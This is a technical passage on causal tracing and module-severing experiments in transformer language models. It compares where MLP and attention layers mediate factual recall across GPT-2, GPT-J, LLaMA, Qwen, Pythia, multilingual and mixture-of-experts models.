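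They then summed the single-layer effects over neighbouring layers. With a window of five, the sum for layer 4 covers layers 2 to 6. Summing blurs the effects across layers as much as restoring a whole window does, but it leaves out interactions between the layers. Any difference between the two curves must therefore come from restoring the layers together.

| Window | Peak of the joint effect, divided by the peak of the summed single effects |
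|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

These figures, which are for noise and probability, are close to those of the imaginary model with independent layers, including the drop between five and ten. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the assumed contribution of 0.5 per layer. With the averages from Meng and colleagues, the same model gives a smaller excess, because ten equal contributions that together raise the probability from 8.47% to 15.0% give a ratio of only 1.27. Facts with unusually large recoveries could raise the ratio, so the average is not enough to determine how much of the excess comes from the probability scale.

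The score difference is better evidence because it doesn't pass through that curve. Zhang and Nanda report that joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, across window sizes, both corruptions and both measures. Some of the excess therefore seems to come from real interaction inside the network.

If restoring either of two layers is enough to bring the answer back, restoring both gains no more than restoring one, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. A joint effect larger than that sum suggests that, on balance, the layers' contributions reinforce each other more than they overlap.

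Knocking out components reverses this logic. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 small with eleven heads, some that copy the right name and some backups that can replace them. Knocking out all eleven together reduced the score difference by 1.30, while the effects of knocking out each one alone added up to only 0.67. The excess is a sign of duplication, since removing one head does little while a backup remains. Knocking out a random set of the same size had an approximately additive effect, so a joint intervention does not automatically exceed the sum of the single effects.

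Causal tracing could use a similar control, restoring ten MLPs scattered through the network instead of ten neighbours. If their combined effect exceeded the sum of their single effects by as much as it does for neighbours, the excess would be little evidence about the middle layers in particular.

### Two explanations for the excess

Zhang and Nanda offer two speculative explanations. One is that restoring a window of layers blocks corrupted information. When the experimenter restores only the MLP output of layer 13, the MLPs in layers 14 to 22 still receive a mostly damaged vector. They may process the restored output unhelpfully or add damaged information to it. Restoring all ten outputs prevents both at that token.

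The other explanation is that the layers perform a crucial computation together. Each might supply part of a description of the Space Needle, for instance, and later attention heads might respond strongly only when enough parts are present. Restoring any single layer would then have little effect, while restoring the window would reveal something true about how the network recalls facts.

Restoring one layer's MLP output at a time, while holding the other nine in the window at their values from the corrupted run, would help separate the two. This prevents the restoration from changing the outputs of later MLPs in the window, the only ones there it could affect. The effects should be measured as differences in score, so that the nonlinear relation between score and probability doesn't distort the comparison.

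Let $J$ be the joint effect of the window, $E_l$ the ordinary effect of restoring layer $l$ alone, and $F_l$ its effect with the others held fixed. Zhang and Nanda's result is that $J$ exceeds $\sum E_l$. The new comparison is between $J$ and $\sum F_l$:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| $J \approx \sum F_l$ | The ten outputs simply add up. Single-layer tests fell short because damaged MLPs higher in the window reacted to the restored output. |
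| $J$ well above $\sum F_l$ | Other parts of the network respond to the combination of outputs, as joint computation would require. |

An intermediate result would mean both explanations are partly right. Restoring an output could still change the outputs of attention modules inside the window, so a stricter version would also hold those fixed.

Kadu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two components of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They measured the effect of intervening on the earlier component while holding the later one fixed, then added the later one's own effect. The total was close to the joint effect of both. They point out that adding two ordinary single-site results is a different calculation, because intervening on the earlier component alone lets the later one recompute its output. It is an open question whether the effects of ten MLPs at a subject token would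 also nearly add up if the later ones were held fixed.

Joint effects are hard to calculate without running the experiment. Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict them from single-site data, using a cubic formula with interaction terms. On new joint interventions, its $R^2$ was −439, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A refitted formula that only added effects reached 0.70. Adding up single effects can therefore be a fair approximation, but finding where it fails requires joint interventions.

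### Which layers does a windowed peak implicate?

The MLP peak at layer 17 in GPT-2 XL comes from restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 together at the last subject token, which recovers about a third of what the noise removes on average. This is evidence about the range as a whole. It doesn't show that all ten outputs are necessary, that they contribute equally, or that layer 17 itself contributes anything. It also doesn't conflict with the hidden-state peak at layer 15, which is inside that range.

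An experimenter can narrow down which layers matter by restoring the window again with one layer left out. If the effect largely disappears without layer 17, that layer matters when the other nine are restored. If the effect hardly changes, the other nine are enough. Testing every layer in the window this way would take ten more runs per prompt and noise draw. This test is more direct than comparing neighbouring windows, which differ in two layers.

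Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. They also advise treating a result from a window as the joint effect of all its layers. Reporting both single-layer and window results would let readers see how much of a peak depends on the window.

Many researchers have kept the original window of ten layers. Park and Jo (2026) restore ten MLP or attention outputs at a time because, they argue, one layer contributes too little to recover the prediction. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also uses windows of ten to reproduce the original plots for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, so each full window covers more than a third of the network. The researchers chose to edit layers 3 to 10 based on a test that needs no window, rather than on the windowed peak. In this test, they restored single hidden states and severed either the MLPs or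 the attention modules at the last subject token.

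## Is it the MLPs or the attention layers that recall the fact?

Restoring a clean hidden state at the last subject token helps GPT-2 XL answer, but this doesn't show what the network does with the state afterwards. Attention at later tokens might read it directly, or the MLPs in higher layers might have to process it first. Meng and colleagues tested this in 2022 by restoring a state while "severing" one kind of module at the same token, which means preventing that module from responding to the restored state.

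### The severing procedure

Take the last subject token $i$ and a layer $l$.

1. Do the corrupted run. Save the MLP output $m_{i*}^{(k)}$ at token $i$ for every layer $k$, and record the probability of the right answer, $P_*[o]$.
2. Run the network again from the same noised embeddings as far as layer $l$, and replace the state at token $i$ with the clean one.
3. In every layer above $l$, replace the MLP output at token $i$ with the saved $m_{i*}^{(k)}$. Let all other modules run as usual.
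4. Record the probability of the right answer and subtract $P_*[o]$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer $l$. Then repeat the experiment with the attention outputs at token $i$ held at their corrupted values instead.

The severed effect is

$$IE^{\,\text{no MLP}}_{i,l} = P_*\!\left[o \;;\; h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow \text{clean},\;\; m_i^{(k)} \leftarrow m_{i*}^{(k)} \text{ for all } k>l\right] - P_*[o]$$

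The baseline is the same as for the ordinary indirect effect, because without any restoration the MLP outputs already have the corrupted values at which they are held. One can therefore subtract the severed effect directly from the ordinary one.

Since a hidden state is a running sum, it is easy to write down what severing removes. At any layer $k$ above $l$, the state at token $i$ differs from its corrupted value by

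$$h_i^{(k)} - h_{i*}^{(k)} = \left(h_{i,\,\text{clean}}^{(l)} - h_{i*}^{(l)}\right) + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(a_i^{(j)} - a_{i*}^{(j)}\right) + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(m_i^{(j)} - m_{i*}^{(j)}\right)$$

Severing the MLPs sets the last sum to zero, and severing attention sets the middle sum to zero. In both cases, the restored information stays in the running sum, where it is still available to later tokens.

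*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) adapts the test to a model that receives a text passage along with the question, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) adapts it to Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

### Severing as a path-specific effect

In Pearl's terms, severing measures a path-specific effect. This is the effect a change has through some paths while the others are blocked, meaning they carry the values they would have had without the change. Here the change is restoring the state, and the blocked paths are those through the MLPs at token $i$.

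Severing the MLPs at one token leaves many other paths open. Attention can still carry the restored state to later tokens, where other MLPs process it. The severed effect therefore excludes only the MLPs at that one token.

Pearl also distinguishes two ways of holding a mediator fixed. In the drug and aspirin example, the natural direct effect is the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when everyone takes the same dose of aspirin. Holding MLP outputs at their corrupted values corresponds to the natural version, and holding them at zero or at an average corresponds to the controlled one.

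A drug has no natural direct effect on a patient who takes aspirin only with the drug and needs both to recover, but it would work if doctors gave the patient aspirin regardless. Similarly, a severed effect of zero shows that restoring a state has no effect while the MLP outputs stay corrupted, but restoring it might still have an effect with other MLP outputs.

The gap between the ordinary and the severed effect measures how much of the effect is lost when the MLP outputs are held at their corrupted values while everything else can still respond to the restored state. Severing therefore tests whether the MLPs' response is necessary. Testing whether it is sufficient would require the opposite experiment, which leaves the state corrupted and inserts only the MLP outputs from the restored run. The two experiments can give different results because the network is nonlinear.

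### How to read the gap

The numbers in this table are invented. They are average indirect effects in percentage points for a network with 48 layers.

| Restored layer | Ordinary effect | MLPs severed | Gap | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| 28 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 44 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

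The state at layer 4 has little effect unless the MLPs above it can process it. The state at layer 20 keeps most of its effect without them, so it must already contain most of what they contribute. The gap is also zero at layer 44, but this is uninformative because few layers remain in which attention could carry information from the state to another token.

Some of this pattern would appear in any network, because restoring a later layer leaves fewer MLPs to sever. Restoring layer 4 leaves 43, restoring layer 28 leaves 19, and restoring the last layer leaves none, so the gap must close by the last layer even if every MLP contributes equally. The evidence is how early and how abruptly the gap closes, and how this compares with attention, where the number of severed modules falls at the same rate.

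The gap at layer 12 reflects only the MLPs in layers 13 and up, because the restored state already includes layer 12's clean MLP output. If the MLPs' contributions were additive, the gap at layer $l$ would be the sum of the contributions from all MLPs above $l$, and the fall in the gap from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$ would be the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$. In the table, the gap is the same at layers 4 and 12, then falls by 4.5 points by layer 20. The MLPs in layers 13 to 20 would therefore contribute most of the gap, even though the gap is largest at lower layers.

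### Results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs in GPT-2 XL and averaged the results over the same 1,000 facts as before. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while the effect of states in higher layers depended little on the MLPs. Severing attention produced no such transition from lower to higher layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers are essential for recalling a fact.

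They think MLP outputs begin to change from keys to values at about layer 18. Below this point, an MLP output mainly helps form the vector that later MLPs use for lookup, while above it the output is more like the information retrieved. Layer 18 is within the range of layers, 13 to 22, that produced the peak MLP effect when restored together. The two results support each other, but they use the same facts and the same kind of noise, so a flaw in the corruption could affect both.

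The average conceals differences between individual traces. In five of ten traces, early states lose their effect when the MLPs are severed, while later states keep theirs. The other five don't fit this typical pattern. For example, restoring states at "Electric" in "Mitsubishi Electric" produces no recovery that severing the MLPs could remove, so the experimenter would have to test "Mitsubishi" instead.

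*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, using 501 facts that the model completes correctly, to find layers to change with MEMIT, a method for inserting thousands of facts into a model at once. Severing the MLPs again opened a large gap, which shrank after layer 8. That layer is a little under a third of the way up GPT-J's 28 layers, somewhat earlier than the transition in GPT-2 XL. Severing attention did not shift the curve.

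"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" edits layers 3 to 8 because the gap between the ordinary curve and the curve with MLPs severed was largest there. If the layers' contributions are additive, this rule finds the layers whose states still need further MLP processing, which may not be the layers that do the processing. A gap that stays large up to layer 8 and then shrinks points at least partly to the MLPs just above layer 8. The ordinary curve also rises and falls for other reasons, so we can't tell from the gap alone which layers do the processing.

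In GPT-J, unlike in GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers at the last subject token had a strong effect. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues think these layers recognise the subject's name and join its pieces together. They took the severing result as evidence that attention there is not an important mediator of recall.

### Corrupted outputs do more than leave a blank

Holding an MLP at its corrupted output removes what it would have computed from the restored state and adds what it computed from the noised subject. If that corrupted output favours another city, it pushes the model away from "Seattle". The gap between the severed and unsevered runs then includes this effect as well as the loss of the MLP's normal contribution.

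Suppose the score of "Seattle" is a sum of contributions. The restored state contributes 1 point by itself, the MLPs contribute 2 more when they respond to it, and their corrupted outputs contribute −1.

| | State | MLPs | Score of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| State restored, MLPs free | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| State restored, MLPs held at corrupted outputs | 1 | −1 | 0 |
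| State restored, MLPs held at neutral outputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Severing lowers the score from 3 to 0, but the missing computation accounts for only 2 of these points, and the harmful outputs account for the other. The state's own contribution may then be barely detectable when measured in probability.

The mixture affects low layers most, because restoring a low layer leaves more corrupted MLP outputs to be added above it. This could exaggerate the transition that Meng and colleagues report. Severing attention is a partial control, since it also inserts corrupted outputs in every layer above the restored one but produces no such gap. However, it's a good control only if corrupted attention outputs are about as harmful as corrupted MLP outputs.

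A direct check would hold each MLP at its average output over many other subjects. The experimenter would then have to measure the baseline again with the same averages in place, because they differ from the values in the corrupted run. If the low layers still lost their effect, injected errors could not be the main reason. The average is not perfectly neutral either, since it may favour common answers and may not match the output for any real subject. Alternatively, the experimenter could train a constant for each MLP output to do as little damage as possible, much as Li and Janson train a constant to replace a subject.

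Swapping in another subject instead of adding noise would change the problem but not remove it. If the Colosseum were the replacement, the saved MLP outputs would come from an ordinary sentence, but they would probably favour "Rome" much more strongly than the outputs from a noised name favour any one city.

### Why severing may underrate attention

An MLP reads only the hidden state at its own token, so restoring that state gives the next MLP a nearly clean input, from which it can compute something close to its normal output. Severing the MLP prevents it from contributing that output.

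Attention at "Needle" brings in information from "Space" and other earlier tokens, but the ordinary restored run leaves the noise on "Space". Attention therefore has little clean information to collect, even when it isn't severed. Replacing its output with the corrupted one may barely reduce the effect of the restoration, however much the network relies on attention in a clean run. Severing also can't test attention below the restored layer, because its output is already part of the clean state. An experimenter could test attention more fairly by restoring the states of all the subject's tokens at a low layer, then severing attention at the last one.

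Severing results from Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) fit this account. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, they ran the test on 100 CounterFact prompts per model, using noise of three standard deviations, and severed the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much the average indirect effect fell.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
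|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Severing the MLPs did far more damage in all four models, which confirms the main result of 2022 well beyond GPT-2 XL. For attention, the agreement is looser. In GPT-2 XL, severing it removed almost a third of the effect, which is hard to call negligible. (The two figures for GPT-2 XL happen to add up to about 100%, but they are not shares of a whole, as the other rows show.)

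In the Qwen model and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token helped a good deal, yet severing attention did almost nothing. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing fails to suppress attention because information can reach its destination by other routes. A simpler explanation is the noise on the rest of the name. A restored attention output is copied from the clean run, so it contains information from the whole name. Severing removes an output computed largely from noised tokens, which carried little useful information.

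Choe and colleagues also tried a knockout in runs with an undamaged prompt. They zeroed the outputs of either the MLPs or the attention modules in five neighbouring layers at the last subject token. They then counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the count fell substantially when they zeroed the early MLPs. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, it also fell substantially when they zeroed early attention. They consider this a more reliable test of attention than severing and conclude that the Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

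The knockout shows that those models need early attention at this token, but it is weak evidence about where facts are stored. Without attention, the network can't combine "Space" and "Needle" there, so a large loss would follow even if the MLPs held every fact. The knockout experiment also counts words related to the subject, whereas the severing experiment measures the probability of one right answer. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because attention could assemble the name and the MLPs could look it up, with each test mainly detecting one of these steps.

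Other ways of removing components also tend to show a larger effect for the MLPs. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that removing MLP outputs affects factual words more than removing attention outputs does, and better separates factual words from function words. But the result depends on which units are compared. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the most influential set of components. When the search included both MLP neurons and attention heads, almost all the components it selected were neurons. The neurons had a stronger combined effect, but there were also far more of them, with 24,576 MLP neurons and only 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium. With each MLP treated as a single unit in LLaMA-13B, the best set of ten components had two MLPs, in layers 5 and 6, and eight attention heads, in layers 11 to 21.

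### Attention and MLPs at the end of the prompt

Severing at the last subject token does not show how the network selects the city at the end of the prompt from whatever it has retrieved about the landmark.

Blocking attention directly tests this stage. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that, in English and other languages, recall drops sharply when the last token can't attend to the subject or the relation in layers 10 to 20. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) added noise to the words that express the relation instead of the subject, and found that attention layers mattered as well as MLPs. The evidence favouring MLPs therefore depends partly on adding noise to the subject.

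Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about this stage in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied facts that change over time in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They compared each prompt with a copy that names a different year and has a different right answer, rather than adding noise.

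They looked for attention heads that change how much they read from the last subject token when the relation changes. They selected the top tenth on one set of facts, then used another set to test the effect of removing only what these heads carried from the last subject token to the end of the prompt. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads that normally carry a similar amount. So the relation influences which heads read from the subject token, and the answer often depends on those heads, which means attention does not simply copy everything at that token forward.

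Their other experiment resembles severing, but at the last token of the prompt. They ran the prompt with the wrong year and measured how what attention carries from the year to the last token differs when the year is right. They added that difference at the last token in every layer, which recovered about 37% to 49% of the score difference between the two answers. When they also held every MLP output at the last token at its value from the wrong-year run, they recovered at most 1%. On this route, attention carries the year to the last token, and the MLPs there turn it into a preference for a team.

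Holding the MLPs at their wrong-year outputs again both removes their support for the right answer and keeps their support for the wrong one. But the baseline includes those same outputs, and Niwa and colleagues measure scores instead of probabilities, so the near-zero recovery is good evidence that the signal from attention has almost no direct effect on the answer.

This result concerns the year, and information about the subject may not take the same route. Niwa and colleagues found that the year also affects the answer through the subject tokens. Replacing the state at the last subject token with one from the right-year run raised the score of the right team and lowered that of the wrong one, most strongly in the middle layers. The balance between the two routes depended on the relation. They tested the routes separately, first letting the subject tokens but not the last token read the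 year, and then the reverse. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about which position someone held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about which sports team someone belonged to.

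## Do other transformer language models show the same pattern?

The 2022 conclusion about GPT-2 XL was that factual recall happens in MLPs in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Most other transformer language models also show strong effects at the subject's tokens in early to middle layers, but whether MLPs or attention modules produce these effects varies between models, and sometimes between tests on the same model. Researchers mostly publish these traces as heat maps without listing the peak layers, so many of the depths below are approximate.

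### GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

Meng and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), GPT-2 Large (36 layers), GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused their GPT-2 XL prompts and dropped those that the larger model would have answered differently.

All four models had an early site at the last subject token where MLPs played a large role, but the effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J, the severing test suggests that MLPs make most of their contribution in about the first 30% of the layers. For GPT-NeoX, the best hint is that "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" edits layers 6 to 10, roughly 14% to 23% of the way up.

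In the larger GPT-NeoX, restoring a state before the last subject token made the right answer less likely, whereas in GPT-2 it had little effect. Perhaps a clean fragment of a name, with noise on the rest, points the model towards a different subject.

The strong early attention effect at the last subject token of GPT-J also appeared in GPT-NeoX. Meng and colleagues suggested that the attention parameters may store more of the facts in these models, or that the models may have too few layers to combine the pieces of a name gradually, so one or two attention layers have to combine them.

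Having fewer layers would explain the GPT-J result better than the GPT-NeoX result, because GPT-NeoX has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. Later traces by Choe and colleagues also count against this explanation. They found a clear attention effect at the last subject token in GPT-2 Large, but not in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) or GPT-2 Medium. If a shortage of layers caused the effect, it should have appeared in the two smaller models rather than in GPT-2 Large.

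The design of the layers may also matter. In GPT-2, each MLP receives the output of the attention module in its own layer. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the two modules run in parallel on the same input, so the lowest MLP can't use any attention output. This could cause the model to assemble names in the very first attention layers. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen models also show strong early attention, and their modules run in sequence, as in GPT-2.

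### Seventeen GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek-distilled models

The broadest comparison is the 2025 study by Choe and colleagues, whose severing results for four models appeared in the previous section. In all, they tested five GPT models, three of Meta's LLaMA models, five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its much larger model R1, so the study doesn't cover any architecture that DeepSeek designed.

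In every model, they restored module outputs and also blocked them with the knockout described earlier, which zeroes outputs in an undamaged run. Restoration shows which outputs are enough to help the answer return, while blocking shows which the model needs to produce words related to the subject.

| Models | Layers | Early modules with strong restoration effects | Early modules that do most damage when blocked |
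|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT models | 12 to 48 | MLPs, and also attention in GPT-2 Large | MLPs in most |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | MLPs | MLPs |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | MLPs | attention |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | MLPs | MLPs |
| Five Qwen-2.5 models, 0.5B to 14B | 24 to 48 | MLPs and attention | attention in most |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | MLPs and attention | attention |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | MLPs and attention | inconsistent |
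| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48 | MLPs and attention | MLPs and attention |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 32 | no clear effect of attention | MLPs |

The tests' results differ most clearly on LLaMA-3.2-3B. Restoring its early MLP outputs helps recover the answer and restoring attention does little, yet blocking early attention does the clearest damage. Both results can be right, because MLP outputs saved from a clean run already reflect the information attention gathered in that run. Restoring them makes attention at that token less necessary, whereas blocking attention in an ordinary run leaves the MLPs without that information.

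In the Qwen models, restoring either attention or MLP outputs helps recover the correct answer. Severing the MLPs did far more damage than severing attention, in the larger Qwen models as well as the small one. Choe and colleagues emphasise attention, but their tests taken together better support a joint role, in which attention is indispensable in most of these models and the MLPs also contribute substantially.

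### How early is Qwen's early attention?

To measure how unevenly the restoration effects were spread over the layers, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. If $x_i$ is the effect at layer $i$ and the model has $L$ layers, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}$$

The coefficient is 0 when all layers have the same effect. It is $(L-1)/L$ when one of the $L$ layers has the entire effect, or 0.96 for a model with 28 layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, the attention effect was highly concentrated and peaked at the fourth layer. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects of both modules were spread more evenly across layers.

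The fourth layer may not be the one that matters. Choe and colleagues adapted the original code, and they give a window size for blocking but not for restoration. If they kept the original ten-layer windows, the maximum is close to the lowest layer on which a complete window can be centered, and Hase and colleagues found that peaks in GPT-J tend to fall at such layers. The decisive attention could then be anywhere in about the lowest ten layers, including the first. Ten-layer windows would also spread the effect of a single layer over ten window positions. For a layer in the middle of a 28-layer model, this would lower the coefficient from 0.96 to 0.64.

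### Do the pieces of a name explain the difference?

Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention in Qwen only joins the pieces of a name, in which case it should matter less when the subject is a single token. They built 100 prompts with one-token subjects, worded so that all the models they compared gave the same answers, and repeated the restoration test on four models. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT family. They infer that the reliance on attention is a property of the model and not a by-product of long names.

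This does count against the simplest version of the name-joining explanation, but it doesn't show that attention stores facts. Suppose the subject is the first token of the prompt. It can then attend only to itself, so every attention weight is 1, and the formula for the attention output reduces to

$$a_1^{(l)} = \sum_{\text{heads}} W h_1^{(l-1)}$$

Apart from rescaling, the attention output here is a fixed linear transformation of the subject's vector. Restoring it adds a transformed copy of the clean subject back into the running sum, and the MLPs in later layers could look up the fact from that copy. Severing those MLPs for one-token subjects would show whether the attention output is enough without them.

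In the same prompts, where the subject is a single token, the effect at the token right after the subject was larger in all four models than with longer names. Choe and colleagues suggest that information in a longer name builds up over several tokens and is combined at the last one, while with a one-token name part of this process happens at the next word. The usual peak at the last subject token may therefore be partly due to the length of the names in CounterFact.

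They also looked for a feature of the architecture that would separate the models that rely on early MLPs from those that rely on early attention, and found none:

- **MLP width.** LLaMA-3.1-8B has the widest MLPs in the comparison, with 14,336 units, and relies on them. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 8,960 units, more than LLaMA-3.2-1B with 8,192, but relies on attention.
- **Number of attention heads.** Over all layers, Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 heads and Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920. Both rely on attention, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, relies on MLPs.
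- **Type of attention.** The LLaMA and Qwen models both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations, but they show different patterns.
- **Vocabulary.** LLaMA-3.2-1B has 128,256 tokens, much closer to Qwen's roughly 152,000 than to GPT-2's 50,257, but its trace looks like GPT-2's.

A combination of these features, or the training data, could still explain the difference. The distilled models' restoration patterns resemble those of the Qwen or LLaMA models they started from, so the cause probably predates DeepSeek's additional training.

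### Pythia and the Seattle prompt

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that the part of a language model's prediction error that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Their explanation is that most layers do similar work and that their errors partly cancel out, as the errors in noisy measurements do when averaged. They used causal tracing to illustrate this on Pythia, a family of models that share the GPT-NeoX architecture.

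They traced six models, with 6, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 36 layers, on one prompt, about the Space Needle. They used one draw of noise, with a standard deviation three times that of the embedding matrix, and restored one hidden state at a time. Only the largest model, Pythia-12B, gave a usable trace. The other five assigned almost no probability to "Seattle" even with the prompt intact, so the noise had nothing to remove.

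In Pythia-12B, restoring the state at any one of the three subject tokens, not only the last, brought back much of the probability in an earlier group of layers. In a later group, restoring the state at "downtown" had the same effect. Within each group, the recovered probability varied from layer to layer with no clear trend, and no single layer stood out. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that many layers hold similar, noisy versions of the same information.

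However, a hidden state is a running sum, so one would also expect a broad group of layers if a single layer retrieved the fact. Every state above that layer would contain the result until attention moved it to another position. Liu and colleagues argue that the recovered probability should then be the same at each of those layers instead of fluctuating. But each restored state meets a different set of damaged states and passes through a different number of remaining layers, which could cause fluctuations without any redundancy. Restoring module outputs one layer at a time would test the redundancy explanation more directly.

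They also compared the sizes of the two groups with the published traces of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and found that the groups grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This is consistent with an early site at a similar relative depth in all four models. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the Pythia-12B trace uses one prompt and one noise draw, while the published averages for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX cover many facts.

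### Prompts in other languages

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, traced three multilingual models. XGLM (32 layers) and EuroLLM (42 layers) process text from left to right, like GPT-2. The third, mT5-xl, has 24 encoder layers that process the prompt in both directions and a decoder that generates the answer. The researchers used prompts in English and ten other languages, but did not trace XGLM or EuroLLM in languages where the model recalled too few facts. The remaining samples ranged from 213 facts for Ukrainian in XGLM to 2,332 for English in EuroLLM.

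The noise was again three standard deviations, with ten draws per fact. For module outputs, Fierro and colleagues set the window to 12% of each model's layers, which came to four layers for XGLM, five for EuroLLM and three for mT5.

EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token, and its pattern was much the same in every language. In mT5, the MLP effect extended across all encoder layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. This is expected because every token in mT5's encoder can attend to the whole name.

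XGLM is the clearest exception to the MLP pattern among these models. It showed no early MLP site, even in English, so the language of the prompt is unlikely to be the cause. Attention did not take the MLPs' place either. The narrower windows and the use of raw scores instead of probabilities make this test stricter than the one from 2022, but EuroLLM still showed the pattern with windows only one layer wider.

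The multilingual models also differed from GPT-2 XL at the end of the prompt, where both MLPs and attention had strong effects shortly before the final layer. In GPT-2 XL, attention dominates there. Fierro and colleagues also compared each module's output at the last token with the vectors of all words in the vocabulary. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the best match for an MLP's output was often the right answer even when no earlier attention module had matched it, so the MLPs weren't merely passing on what attention had found. In English, however, attention modules led in this comparison too.

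The comparison between modules depended on the measure. When Fierro and colleagues measured EuroLLM's effects by probability, attention at the last subject token seemed more important than the MLPs at the end of the prompt. They regard this as an overestimate of attention's importance and base their conclusions on scores instead.

Larger models show a similar pattern across languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) restored single hidden states to trace facts about capital cities in Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B, using prompts in English and translations into other European languages. The traces fell in similar layers in each language, with one group of states with strong effects at the subject in the middle layers and another later on. Schut and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the country in the earlier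 group and recalls its capital in the later one. Under the localized factual association hypothesis, however, the subject's properties are already retrieved at its last token.

Schut and colleagues' prompts are unusual in putting the relation before the subject. In "The capital of Canada is", the state at "Canada" can already reflect that the question is about a capital, whereas the state at "Needle" in the Seattle prompt can't reflect a relation that comes later. Because models are more confident in some languages than in others, Schut and colleagues also varied the amount of noise so that it always pushed the probability of the answer below a set threshold. This makes the corrupted runs more comparable, but it may mean stronger noise for some languages. Names also split into different numbers of tokens in different languages, so they had to use rules of thumb to align the traces.

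### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixtral-8x22B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router chooses among alternative MLPs, or experts, in each layer. Its trace shows that the effect at the subject isn't limited to models with one MLP per layer. Schut and colleagues restored whole hidden states, so their trace doesn't show which experts contributed.

Lu and colleagues restored the output of the experts in a single layer, but only at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. They used 256 facts per model, half to choose a layer and half to test it, and measured the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring layer 44 of 48 had the largest effect, raising this difference by 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the next best layer. In Mixtral-8x7B, the effect was spread over more layers and occurred earlier in the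 network. Layer 19 of 32 was the best on the facts used to choose a layer, but on the test facts it raised the difference by 0.46, slightly less than the 0.50 for layer 21.

Each layer of the Qwen3 model has 128 experts and uses eight of them per token. One expert in layer 44 supplied about half of that layer's gain on average, but it never made the right answer the model's top choice. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact didn't help, so what it adds depends on the fact.

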